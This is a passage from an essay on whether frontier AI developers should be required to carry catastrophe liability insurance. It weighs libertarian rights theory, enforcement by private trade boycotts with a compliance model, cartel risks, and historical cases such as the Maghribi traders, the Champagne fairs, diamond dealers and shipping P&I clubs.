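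He also weakens his own case by writing that no group may force another to assume its risks. He had in mind people who make others guarantee their incomes, but Soares could say the same about an uninsured developer.

*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) defends a version of Rothbard's line between beginning an aggressive act and only making one more likely. An armed robber who tries to enter your home has begun an aggressive act, while known robbers who get together for pizza have only made a robbery more likely. Warren admits in a footnote that this test would not obviously justify bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. That gap matters a good deal for AI, because training a frontier model is rather like a dangerous science experiment.

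Some believers in natural rights make an exception for imminent catastrophe. Warren's example is Professor Evil, who can destroy reality by pressing a button on his machine. But a disaster that might happen this century is hardly imminent, and once it became imminent, it might be too late for either force or insurance to help.

### A revolver with many chambers

Zwolinski (2013), in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, argues that the principle must either permit every risk until it does harm or permit no risk at all. He borrows an example from David Friedman, an economist who, like Rothbard, favors having no state, but who defends this by its results. Someone puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at your head and pulls the trigger. Almost everybody would call that wrong even if the gun didn't fire. But drivers and pilots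 also impose a small chance of death on strangers, and few people want to ban driving.

Most people would judge a risk by how likely and how bad the harm is, how much the activity matters, and what a safer alternative would cost. Zwolinski objects that an absolute ban on aggression gives these factors no weight.

Forecasts of extinction from AI can be put in the same terms. The superforecasters' 0.38% is one bullet in about 263 chambers, with the gun pointed at everyone. The 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 is one bullet in 20 chambers.

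Rothbard can condemn pointing a revolver at somebody whatever the odds that it fires, because the act is already an overt threat. He quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who requires that an act be more than "risky" and that the person intend a crime before anyone may forcibly stop it. On this view, someone who aims a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet commits an assault, but nobody may forcibly stop a laboratory with a five-in-six chance of accidentally releasing a plague until the germs get out. AI developers don't intend to kill anybody, so they too could run almost any risk.

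Zwolinski (2016), in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, proposes a more moderate ban on aggression. Such a ban could cover uninsured catastrophic risk, but somebody would have to decide which risks were large enough to count.

Walter Block, an economist in Rothbard's tradition, defends the strict principle against Friedman. In *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory*, Block (2019) insists that rights cannot conflict, because otherwise libertarians would have nothing to guide them. If he is right, a developer's right to do what it likes with its own computers and its neighbours' right not to face the danger cannot both be unlimited.

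In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control*, Block and Block (2000) base the limit on what a weapon can do, asking whether its owner could use it purely in self-defence. A bazooka passes because its power reaches only the people its owner aims at. A nuclear bomb fails, and according to Fegley and Dominiak, in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, Block and Block treat merely possessing one on Earth as aggression. Fegley and Dominiak object that whether people feel threatened cannot determine whether someone has attacked them.

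A similar question gives a plausible answer for aircraft and nuclear power stations, though they aren't weapons. A plane or a reactor can work for decades without hurting anyone outside it, so owning one is not aggression, even though a crash or a meltdown would hurt bystanders. An AI model that answers questions looks like the reactor, while one that its developers could not control would look more like the bomb. Insurance changes neither verdict, because it doesn't make a bomb easier to confine. Block's approach therefore suggests either leaving a developer alone or banning what it does, but not making insurance compulsory.

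### Nozick's compromise

Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, defended a minimal state against Rothbard, who wanted no state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked whether people violate others' rights by acting without enough money or liability insurance to cover the risks.

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if that person compensates everyone put at risk, hurt or not. Ordinary liability takes the second approach. Soares's advance payments take the third, which Nozick thought fairer but enormously cumbersome.

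Nozick noticed that people can convert payment for bearing a risk into payment for suffering the harm, and the reverse. If everyone at risk gets a little money, they can pool it to compensate the unlucky few. If the law promises compensation to the estates of the dead, people can sell their right to it while they are alive. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 million payment would sell for up to $100. Such sales would work for plane crashes but not for extinction, because no buyer could expect to collect.

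Nozick also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's idea that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. Nozick noted that this is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks. For frontier AI, the bargain is unfair to nearly everyone, since a few companies endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them. This is probably the best reason to treat an uninsured AI developer differently from an uninsured cyclist.

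Nozick was torn about whether to let people take risks when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Almost everything people do adds to somebody's risk, so a society that banned all uncovered risks would not be very free. A person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime and never hurt anyone. But Nozick could not see why some people should bear the costs of others' freedom.

His answer was a principle of compensation. If people forbid someone to do a risky thing that is a normal part of life, they must compensate that person for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for the epileptic's taxis. But they owe nothing to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process and has other ways to make a profit. A frontier developer resembles the manufacturer because it could go on selling its existing models, so people who stopped it from training a more dangerous one without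 insurance would owe it nothing. Requiring insurance is also milder than a ban, at least where a developer can find an insurer.

Nozick never found a principled place to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. One option is a fixed limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm times its size, above which an act violates your rights. But natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates your rights, so the limit could not be more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death has an expected harm of one penny, so overtaking a cyclist might violate the cyclist's rights.

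For AI, however, the exact threshold may hardly matter. If a life is valued at $10 million, the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is an expected harm of $38,000 to each person, and even the sceptics' 0.12% is $12,000. Any threshold that permitted those risks would permit almost any risk. The forecasts cover the whole industry, though, and Nozick warned that many people's small risks can add up to a large one for which nobody in particular is responsible. If ten developers each ran an independent 0.5% risk, the total would be nearly 5%, and each could call its own share acceptable. Nozick thought that rationing such risks would normally take some central authority, which Rothbard wanted to avoid.

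Warren raises two other problems for Nozick. Nozick would let people forbid an activity either because they know it is dangerous or because they know too little about its risks, and the second reason could justify stopping almost any new technology. His compensation also requires a fair price for something the owner never agreed to sell, and without a sale no market sets that price. Warren nevertheless notes that, since Nozick wrote, more rights theorists have accepted a right not to face risks of harm.

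### Can anyone invent an externality?

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people who never agreed to it. One reader of Soares's essay objected that anybody could justify restricting a libertarian by making up an externality. For example, a religious majority might demand payment from gay couples for the hurricanes it expects God to send. Others replied that this is a factual dispute of the kind courts exist to settle.

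That reply deals with the hurricane but not with real harms that nobody has a right to avoid. In Rothbard's example, a man who sells razor blades loses money when a rival brings out a better blade, but the rival has not wronged him. Rothbard would therefore count only physical invasions of people or their property as wrongs. Soares's argument would then cover an AI that released a virus but not one that put people out of work. It would also leave out a chatbot that ruined someone's reputation, since Rothbard thinks nobody owns what others think of them.

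Physical invasion is still a very broad category. Zwolinski points out that smoke from a fireplace invades the neighbours' property, so a consistent believer in non-aggression would have to ban fireplaces. Rothbard softened his position on pollution in a 1982 article, which would let an airport keep making noise if it was there before the houses. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, thinks that article undid Rothbard's hard line in practice, and that libertarian principle has no clear way to decide which emissions are reasonable. Restricting the argument to physical harm excludes the invented externalities, but it doesn't show which real ones are serious enough to require insurance.

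### Who decides the odds?

Another reader wanted clear rules because governments tend to expand their power. If people could be punished for harm they might do, whoever estimated the odds would have wide discretion and could use it against anything unpopular. This is a serious objection to apocalypse insurance, because forecasters disagree so widely that whoever chose the forecasters would largely set the price.

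This objection is weaker against ordinary liability cover. If a law only requires a frontier developer to carry $10 billion of cover, an insurer with its own money at stake, rather than officials, estimates the odds of a disaster. Officials still have to choose the amount and decide which companies need the cover.

Rothbard would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force. If a court is unsure, he thinks it should risk letting an aggressor go rather than risk coercing an innocent person. That is a humane rule for a shoplifter, where a mistake means a shopkeeper loses some stock, but it is much harder to accept when a mistake could kill a million people.

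One commenter suggested shifting part of the burden to the person who creates the danger. A neighbour who wanted to build a nuclear reactor ought to publish the safety plans and let outsiders inspect the site, and refusing would be a reason to think the reactor unsafe. An AI developer could meet such a demand by showing its systems to an insurer. But a frightened public could keep asking for more, and the commenter admitted that obligations that depend on what people happen to demand make poor law.

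### What each side has to concede

Soares cannot say that every uncovered risk is theft, because then nearly everyone who drives would be a thief. He accepts that some harms are too small to be worth billing for, but a theft too small to prosecute is still a theft. He needs something like Fried's bargain to explain why everyday risks are permissible and a frontier AI developer's are not. He also has to trust somebody to estimate how likely the harms are.

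Rothbard's followers must either accept the laboratory with the five-in-six chance of a plague or admit that a large enough risk can justify force before any harm is done. If they admit this, their disagreement with Soares is about how dangerous AI is, no longer about rights.

They also have no grounds to object if other people refuse to deal with an uninsured developer. Rothbard held that people have every right to boycott, even for trivial or immoral reasons. A cloud company that turned away a developer for being uninsured would wrong nobody, even if Rothbard is right that the developer hasn't wronged anybody.

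## How could the requirement be enforced without force?

In his 2023 essay, Soares wrote that AI companies should have to pay for apocalypse insurance or shut down, and that other people could insist on this without violence. He imagined a basic trade agreement covering "no stealing" and "cover your liabilities", which everyone would have to accept before others did business with them. The penalty for breaking it would be "being unable to trade with civilized people" rather than prison.

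He doubts that the world could organize this, so he campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI development that states would enforce. He would prefer the trade agreement if people took the danger seriously enough. He did not specify its terms.

### Refusing to trade is different from using force

*Contracts Without Government* separates coercive ways of enforcing a contract from non-coercive ones, such as ostracism, boycotts and bad-mouthing. A cloud company that closes an uninsured developer's account uses no force, because it only withholds its own service. A guard who breaks into the developer's data centre and unplugs the servers uses force, whoever employs the guard.

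Libertarian writers often combine arbitration with private security. One reader of Soares's essay wanted arbitration firms and private security companies to enforce proof of insurance. The idea comes from anarcho-capitalism, the view that competing firms could replace the state. In Rothbard's version, which Caplan summarizes on EconLog (2009), people would subscribe to police firms, which could still make arrests. These firms would hire private courts to settle disputes between them, and the courts would attract customers by offering good laws.

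Another reader objected that all rights depend on violence in the end, which is partly right. A chip maker can refuse to sell to a developer only if the developer can't take the chips anyway, and the police usually prevent that. The trade agreement itself would need no force, but it would rely on somebody to protect property.

### What the agreement would contain

Each developer would sign an agreement to hold liability cover of at least a set amount, such as the $10 billion in the earlier examples. Its suppliers, lenders and big customers would sign too, because they would enforce it. Like a legal mandate, the agreement would have to limit what the insurance could exclude.

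The people most likely to get hurt will not have signed any agreement, so developers would also have to promise to answer claims from any outsider, in an ordinary court or before an arbitrator.

Developers would also need to prove that they are insured. In *Privately Produced Law*, Bell describes medieval surety groups, whose members vouched for one another, and writes that nobody would deal with a person who had no bond. A modern equivalent could be a public register showing each developer's insurer, the policy's limit and exclusions, and the date it ends. One of Soares's readers imagined a similar system for nuclear reactors, in which a respected group of evaluators would give a reactor an approval number that anyone could check on the group's website.

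The insurer should write the entry, since the developer has a reason to exaggerate. The insurer should have to report a cancellation within days. Someone must also check that the insurer could pay claims. If developers paid for this, the checkers would have the same reason to be lenient that Weil sees in paid auditors, so it would be better for suppliers and lenders to share the cost.

A developer that let its entry lapse would be in breach. It would therefore have to show suppliers that it was insured, rather than leaving them to find out that it was not.

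Some disputes would need an arbitrator. Suppose an insurer cancels a policy because the developer started a large training run without telling it, and the developer replies that the run was a routine update. Suppliers may ruin an innocent company if they cut the developer off immediately, but if they wait a year for a ruling, the developer will have finished the run. The agreement could give the arbitrator 30 days to decide and make the developer pause the run until then.

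The arbitrator would have no police to carry out the ruling. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden, 2020) explains that models of this kind of justice rely on third parties to punish people who ignore a ruling, which they do because they expect to deal with one another again. It adds that the models usually assume some parties are strong and others weak, without explaining how they became so. A developer far ahead of its rivals would be one of the strong ones, and might ignore a ruling that a weaker company would obey.

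After a ruling against a developer, the members would refuse to do business with it. Their contracts would need to include a clause allowing this beforehand, because a cloud company that cut off a paying customer without one would be breaking its contract. New sales could stop at once and existing services after a few weeks, which would give the developer's customers time to switch.

Members would also have to refuse anyone who went on dealing with the developer. Without a limit, this duty could extend to companies that had hardly heard of the dispute, such as a firm that cleans the offices of a supplier's supplier. The duty would probably have to stop at the developer's direct partners, who could easily check the register.

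Finally, an excluded developer needs a way to be readmitted. If it only had to buy a policy, it would go uninsured until it was caught and buy one then. It should also have to pay the premiums it skipped, settle any claims from the uninsured period, and stay excluded for a fixed time. Permanent exclusion is a harsher threat, but people may not believe it would last. After a few years, the developer would have offered to insure, its old suppliers would want its business, and both sides would gain by ignoring the rule.

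### When a developer would comply

A developer compares the premium with what exclusion would cost it. Let *c* be the yearly premium and *V* the developer's yearly gain from trade. Let *b* be the share of that trade that others would refuse after a breach, and *q* the chance each year that they find out. The developer discounts next year's money by a factor *δ*, so if *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

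A developer that always insures earns *V − c* a year, which is worth *(V − c) ÷ (1 − δ)* today. Suppose that an uninsured developer earns *V* this year. Next year it either goes on as before or, with probability *q*, loses the share *b* of its trade for good. The value today of going uninsured, *W*, is therefore:

*W = V + δ[(1 − q)W + q(1 − b)V ÷ (1 − δ)]*

Solving for *W* and comparing the two values shows that the developer will insure if:

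*c ≤ bV × δq ÷ (1 − δ + δq)*

The first part, *bV*, is what a developer loses from a year of exclusion. The fraction is the share of an uninsured developer's future that it can expect to spend excluded, with later years given less weight.

Suppose a developer gains $10 billion a year from trade and would lose half of that if caught without insurance. If it cares a lot about the future (*δ* = 0.9) and has a 50% chance of being caught each year, it will pay a premium of up to about $4.1 billion. If it cares much less (*δ* = 0.5) and has only a 20% chance of being caught, it will pay up to about $0.8 billion. The $10 billion policy described earlier cost $900 million, so the first developer would buy it, but the second might not. The second developer's decision would be close if it were rich enough to pay its own claims, because the policy would then save it about $75 million a year in claims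 on average.

A public register helps because it raises the chance of detection. If a missing certificate always exposes the developer within a year, *q* is 1, and the impatient developer will pay up to $2.5 billion. Readmission reduces the amount a developer will pay. If exclusion lasts only a year, after which the developer can start cheating again, the fraction becomes *δq ÷ (1 + δq)*.

| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Yearly chance of detection (*q*) | Highest premium, exclusion for good | Highest premium, exclusion for one year |
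|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $4.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | 1 | $4.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

These figures assume that a developer loses half its gains if half its partners refuse to deal with it. If it can buy the same computing elsewhere for slightly more, *b* is much smaller than the share of partners who refuse. But *b* can be larger than that share if one of those partners sells something no one else can supply.

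The threat is weakest against the developers that most need deterring. Insurers would charge a reckless developer more, which gives it more reason to go uninsured. A developer that expects to have an unbeatable lead in two years may not care who will trade with it in five years, so its *δ* would be low.

A boycott by half of its partners could not make this developer pay more than $5 billion a year, however good the detection. Under Soares's proposal, a developer responsible for a fifth of the risk would owe $24 billion a year at the superforecasters' price. It would rather stay uninsured and keep the remaining $5 billion of gains. Only a nearly complete boycott would make it choose between paying and shutting down, as Soares wants.

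### Why partners would be tempted to keep trading

A supplier that refuses to trade with an uninsured developer loses money. If a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from such a developer and cuts it off, the company loses that revenue and the developer may move to a rival. The world would be hardly any safer, and everybody would share the benefit of any extra safety. Each supplier would therefore like the others to refuse while it goes on selling.

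Breaking the boycott also becomes more profitable as the boycott grows. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter, 2005) gives the example of medieval merchants who boycotted cities whose princes had seized their goods. When few merchants were left, each became more valuable to the prince, so merchants could believe his promise to treat them well and had a reason to return. Similarly, the last company willing to rent computers to an excluded developer could charge it a very high price.

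The duty to refuse boycott-breakers is meant to stop this. The same formula applies to the cloud company, with the $1 billion it gives up replacing the premium. If the company is patient, has an even chance of getting caught, and would lose half its trade with other members, it will join the boycott as long as that trade is worth at least $2.4 billion a year. A large cloud company probably does that much trade with other members. But they may need the cloud company more than it needs them, which would make them reluctant to cut it off.

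Those members would need a reason to punish the cloud company, and others would need a reason to punish them if they didn't. The agreement can deal with this by treating any failure to refuse as the same breach, so that anyone who lets a breach pass is cut off next. Game theorists have shown that such a threat can sustain almost any cooperative arrangement if people care enough about the future. Cowen and Sutter point out that people also need the right expectations. Each supplier does best by doing what it expects the others to do, whether that is refusing or continuing to sell.

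Moving from the second situation to the first is difficult because nobody wants to be the only one refusing. One solution is a conditional promise. For instance, a supplier could sign now but take on the duty only when companies with 60% of the market have signed. Signing early would then have almost no downside, although a supplier that expected to profit from the boycott would still stay out.

Some partners would refuse to deal with the uninsured even without an agreement to do so. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993) distinguishes self-interested boycotts from altruistic ones. People avoid doing business with a known thief out of self-interest, so they don't need a rule telling them to. Boycotting someone for being uncharitable is altruistic, because uncharitable people are perfectly good customers.

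Only some businesses would have a selfish reason to boycott an uninsured developer. A bank that lends to the developer would, because one accident could bankrupt the developer before it repaid the loan. A cloud company would too, if victims could sue it when the developer couldn't pay. But most suppliers get paid monthly and would lose little if the developer went bankrupt. Trout's plan to make the developer alone liable for catastrophes would remove the cloud company's selfish reason to insist on insurance, which would weaken enforcement by boycott.

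Refusals to deal that are motivated by self-interest could still be enough to make a developer buy an ordinary policy. The patient developer in the example would pay the $900 million premium if it otherwise stood to lose just 11% of its gains from trade. If refusals by banks and a few nervous suppliers would cause that loss, the agreement would not need its most intrusive term, the duty to punish boycott-breakers.

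### Could the group become a cartel?

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a more basic problem in a 1992 article on anarcho-capitalism, which is that a group of companies that can punish outlaws can use the same power against competitors. The formula holds whether or not *c* is an insurance premium, so the same threat would make the patient developer pay up to $4.1 billion a year in dues to its rivals.

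In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen argues that private police firms need one another's cooperation. A shopper doesn't mind using a supermarket that is in a price war with another, but nobody wants a police firm whose decisions the other firms ignore. Ordinary cartels tend to collapse because a member cuts its prices or a cheaper newcomer appears. A network of police firms can refuse to deal with either one, and can eventually divide up the territory and impose taxes.

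David Friedman had replied to the 1992 article in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen, Friedman argued that outlaw firms would lose customers without any organized punishment, because they would have to settle disputes by fighting, which is expensive. Friedman also expected there to be too many firms for a cartel to form.

Cowen answered that an outlaw firm might do well by promising criminals never to hand them over, so somebody would have to shut it down. He also noted that today's many police forces cooperate. On this view, what matters is the number of bodies with the final word in a dispute, which is likely to be small.

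In Liberty Matters' *Comment on Roderick T. Long on Gustave de Molinari* (2013), Friedman explained more fully how firms could cooperate without a central body. Each pair of firms would choose a private court, and no committee could expel anyone. Both firms would accept the court's rulings, because a firm that ignored a ruling against its own customer could expect the other firm to do the same next time.

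But Friedman was not satisfied with the older argument that customers would rise up against a cartel, since many tyrannies have survived. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, he accepts that nothing can guarantee that private protectors will never become rulers, but expects them to have less power than governments do.

Caplan and Edward Stringham gave a different reply in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003). They argue that Cowen confused cooperation that enforces itself with cooperation that does not. Two police firms that use an arbitrator both gain by avoiding a fight, so neither has a reason to cheat, whereas two firms that agree to charge high prices each gain by secretly charging less. People could therefore succeed at arbitration and still fail to maintain a cartel.

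They support this with cases from other industries. Thousands of banks belong to Visa and MasterCard and still compete with one another for cardholders. In 1993, Caplan had accepted that American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, might explain this. But the Suffolk Bank, which cleared other banks' notes in New England long before such laws existed, lost many of its clients when a rival opened in 1858.

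In their 2005 paper, Cowen and Sutter accepted that running a cartel takes more cooperation than settling disputes, but replied that the gap is smaller than it looks because an arbitration network already needs rules for admitting members, expelling them and choosing arbitrators. In their example, the members vote not to admit a new firm called Young Guns and forbid one another to use arbitration with it, so it must either fight every dispute or give in. The network can threaten to stop hiring any arbitrator who helps Young Guns, or let it use arbitration and tell the arbitrator to favour the members.

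Members could also use expulsion to spread rules that have nothing to do with the network's purpose. Cowen and Sutter imagine a two-thirds majority forcing one firm to ban drugs because the other firms' customers dislike drugs. Their real example is the association now known as the NCAA, which American colleges set up in the early 1900s to make football less violent and which later punished colleges that paid their players.

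Caplan's defence of private police does little to help Soares's proposal. His answer to Cowen works because it is in people's own interest to refuse to deal with violent people. But for many suppliers, refusing to deal with an uninsured developer would mean giving up profit for the benefit of others, as charging cartel prices does. A network strong enough to make them all refuse would probably also be strong enough to fix prices.

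A group of big AI companies could also use that power to shut out start-ups. They could set the minimum cover at $20 billion, which they could afford but a start-up could not, and present it as a safety rule. If they also owned the only mutual insurer, they could refuse to insure the start-up and then boycott it for being uninsured.

The agreement could make this harder. A developer's competitors should not decide whether it gets in, and anyone who meets a published standard should be able to join. Several insurers and registers could compete, as card networks do. Caplan's outline also suggests keeping the group weak. A professional association that only arranges meetings can't bully its members much, because they lose little by leaving, but for the same reason it can't make a developer buy insurance.

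Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers and with Caplan that the networks might be weak. But a successful cartel of police firms could do so much harm that even a small chance of one would put most people off private law. Hanson suggested letting private firms make and enforce law while a central government defended the country and stopped the firms from colluding. A government could supervise the AI agreement in the same way. Antitrust law would probably require it to, since American law already restricts agreements among competitors not to deal with somebody. The state would still have a smaller role than if it imposed the insurance requirement itself.

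### Is this a state by another name?

A reader of Soares's essay asked who would jail AI researchers who refused to buy insurance, and why that body wouldn't just be a state. Under Soares's proposal, nobody would. Researchers who refused could keep working with their own money and computers, and with anyone still willing to trade with them.

A state is different because it claims the sole right to use force in its territory, even over people who never signed a contract with it. Private security firms that agreed on one set of rules and shut down uninsured laboratories would come very close to that. Cowen thinks such a network would in effect be a government, perhaps a small one. In Cowen's account, police firms become a government through steps that include forced taxation and violence against rivals. Suppliers who can only stop selling can't take those steps. They can form a cartel, but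 an outsider who does without their goods has no obligation to them.

This difference gets smaller as the boycott grows. A developer that has lost access to chips, electricity and banks is not much freer than one whose licence the government has cancelled. The boycotted developer may be worse off. A developer could challenge the government in court, and its staff could vote against the ministers responsible, but members of a private agreement would answer to nobody outside it unless they chose to.

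In *The Fallacy of the Anarchist Order*, Hedoin criticizes economists who show that people without a state can settle into a lasting order and then treat this as proof that the order is good. The compliance condition likewise shows when a developer would give in to a boycott, but not whether the members' demand is good or harmful.

In defense of private agreements, one reader argued that if companies can't organize one, voters won't organize good government either, because they have just as little reason to make the effort. But states already exist and can collect fines from people who never agreed to pay them, while the trade agreement would have to win over its members one at a time. An agreement that covered half of a developer's trade would probably be enough to make a patient company buy a $10 billion policy, though the company could still refuse. To stop a company determined to go without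 insurance, the members would have to control nearly everything it needs to operate, which would give them the same power over every other developer.

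## Has refusal to trade made people keep rules or carry insurance before?

Traders have refused to deal with cheats for centuries, and some industries still turn away anyone who cannot show proof of insurance. Courts and governments helped with enforcement in nearly every case, and historians disagree about how much they helped.

### Merchants who shunned cheats

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa, known as the Maghribi traders, did business from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Old Cairo with goods to sell in Palermo would often send them to an agent there, who could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Avner Greif defends his 1989 theory that agents stayed honest because one who cheated a merchant would lose the chance to work for the others. News of cheating travelled by letter, and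 more than 800 of the traders' documents survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo kept them.

In Greif's theory, even merchants who had not been cheated had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating this year, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to him. A bonus of $10 a year, on top of what he could earn elsewhere, is enough to keep him honest, because a lifetime of such bonuses is worth $100 today. Now suppose any job has a one in five chance of ending each year because trade has shifted. An honest agent would soon find another job, but a cheat whom everyone else shunned would not, so a merchant would have to pay him a bonus of $28 a year to keep him honest. Every merchant would rather hire the honest agent. This works only if merchants expect one another to shun cheats. Otherwise, a cheat has as much to lose as anyone else and costs no more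 to employ.

The Cambridge economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie doubt that the group punished anyone collectively. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they point out that the traders registered partnerships in Jewish courts, took some disputes to Muslim judges, and sometimes had the authorities send soldiers to collect a debt. The traders also formed partnerships with Muslims, whom the group could not have expelled. News was slow and often disputed, and two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. And if an accused agent had to pay compensation before people would deal with him again, a merchant could profit from a false accusation.

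Much of the argument is about a few letters. In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that everyone he met accused him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif says merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the letter names only one man who had stopped writing to him, in Old Cairo, and that the two were doing business again within four years. They also say someone had accused Abun in a court. Greif replies that the word they read as "court" means a hall where people gather, and that Abun wrote in another letter that nobody in those lands would be his partner. Abun's friends plainly shunned him, but it is less clear that the whole trading community did.

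In another dispute, from about 1040, a merchant in Old Cairo appealed to a court several times against his agent in Tunisia, without success. He threatened to publicize the agent's conduct to Jewish communities in east and west. People who owed the agent money then withheld payment, although Edwards and Ogilvie think they were reacting to a separate debt. If Greif is right, public shame worked where the court had failed, but the merchant still used the court to make his accusation.

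Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) found that less than 1% of the content of the documents concerns legal activity. Greif also says that the works his critics cite describe only four lawsuits between merchants and agents. But lawsuits would be rare if the threat of one was enough to deter cheating, just as boycotts would be rare if agents feared them. Greif accepts that courts helped by making cheating public and by settling simple debts.

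Greif's critics have also moved closer to his view. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements. According to *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, a page on Greif's website, they also say that the evidence is too thin to show how much courts mattered compared with reputation.

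Lisa Bernstein's *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) suggests how reputation could have worked without every trader hearing about every dispute. Bernstein, a law professor, studied more than 200 of the letters and found tight clusters of traders in each town, with a smaller number of strong ties between towns. A merchant in Palermo could ask one trusted contact in Old Cairo before hiring someone. This would let a large and scattered group punish cheats. Bernstein describes how the traders might have managed with few lawsuits, but does not show that they did.

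The traders also stopped sending goods to Sicily when its ruler charged them an extra tariff, and he dropped the tariff after a year, according to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*.

### A judge with no police

At a big market, a trader may know no one who can vouch for a stranger. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a record-keeper could solve this problem. The paper was inspired by the fairs of Champagne, in what is now France, where Flemish cloth sellers met Italian merchants in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. It was also inspired by the "law merchant", a body of commercial rules that merchants are supposed to have developed for themselves.

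In their model, a trader pays a judge a small fee before each deal to learn whether the other person has any unpaid judgments, and refuses to deal honestly with anyone who does. A trader who is cheated can complain to the judge only if he paid the fee for that deal. The judge can't force the cheat to pay and can only record that the judgment is unpaid.

Suppose an honest deal earns each side $1, while cheating an honest partner earns $7. Each trader pays the judge 33 cents per deal, a complaint costs the victim $3, and half of any compensation is lost, perhaps because the cheat has to sell land far from the fair. The judge orders the cheat to pay $6, which cancels his extra gain from cheating. The victim receives $3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining. The cheat pays so that he can keep trading, which will earn him 67 cents per deal after the fee. If a dollar from the next deal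 is worth 90 cents to him now, the right to go on trading is worth just over $6.

So the system only just works. If people traded less often, and a dollar from the next deal was worth only 80 cents now, the right to trade would be worth $2.67 and the cheat would refuse to pay the fine. This is the compliance condition described earlier, with the fine in place of the insurance premium. The judge could also demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to record false judgments against them. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can still work under some threats of this kind, but they do not examine them all.

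The real Champagne fairs had judges with police. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs*, found that the counts of Champagne, who earned a great deal from the fairs, ran courts that foreign merchants could use. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed wardens, who by the 1260s could seize goods, impose fines and jail people. Town and church courts competed for the merchants' cases, which gave judges a reason to rule impartially.

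Exclusion from the fairs did happen, but the threat usually came from a ruler. In 1242–43, robbers from Piacenza attacked Italian merchants on their way to Champagne, and the count of Champagne threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. In 1221, the countess of Flanders borrowed a large sum at the fairs on condition that the count would ban all Flemish merchants if she didn't repay. Such bans punished people who had done nothing wrong, but the threat of them gave whole cities a reason to control their own citizens.

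The model still explains well how a register and a boycott could work together, but it is doubtful as history. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some scholars doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

### New York's diamond dealers

Bernstein's 1992 study of New York's diamond dealers describes a modern trade that ran largely on reputation. Dealers lent one another valuable stones and agreed big sales with a handshake. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club promised to take their disputes to its own arbitrators, who were dealers and knew what a stone was worth. The arbitrators kept a ruling secret as long as the loser paid. If not, the club posted the loser's name for other members to see and informed diamond exchanges in other countries.

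This makes it easy to find out who has defaulted. Other dealers have a selfish reason to refuse to trade with a defaulter, because they don't want to lend a diamond to someone who ignored a ruling. For a long time many dealers also belonged to the same close-knit Jewish communities, so a cheat could lose friends as well as customers.

The state still has a limited role. Someone who wins an arbitration can ask a New York court to enforce the award, and the court will not normally reconsider who was right. The club can also expel a member without breaking any law. Barak Richman, another legal scholar, argued in 2017 that the system was breaking down because changes in the world market had left dealers with less future business to protect.

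### How shipowners came to need insurance

The diamond club protects its members from one another, but a ship can also harm people who never agreed to deal with its owner, for example by spilling oil on a beach or sinking in a harbor. Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs insure shipowners against claims for such harm. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes similar clubs for AI and describes how the shipping clubs began. In 1854 a British law exposed shipowners to new claims, including for injuries to crew and passengers. Ordinary insurers did not want the business, so in 1855 some owners set up a club to insure one another.

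The clubs are non-profit mutuals, and members may have to pay more if claims turn out high. A club can raise an owner's payments or refuse cover if the owner neglects safety or fails to train the crew. Twelve clubs now belong to an International Group that covers more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships.

The clubs share their biggest claims. If a ship caused $500 million of damage, its own club would pay the first $10 million. All 12 clubs would share the next $90 million, and insurers that the clubs hire together would pay most of the remaining $400 million. This outside cover goes up to $3.1 billion for one accident. Beyond that, the clubs could ask their members for more money, up to a total of about $9 billion.

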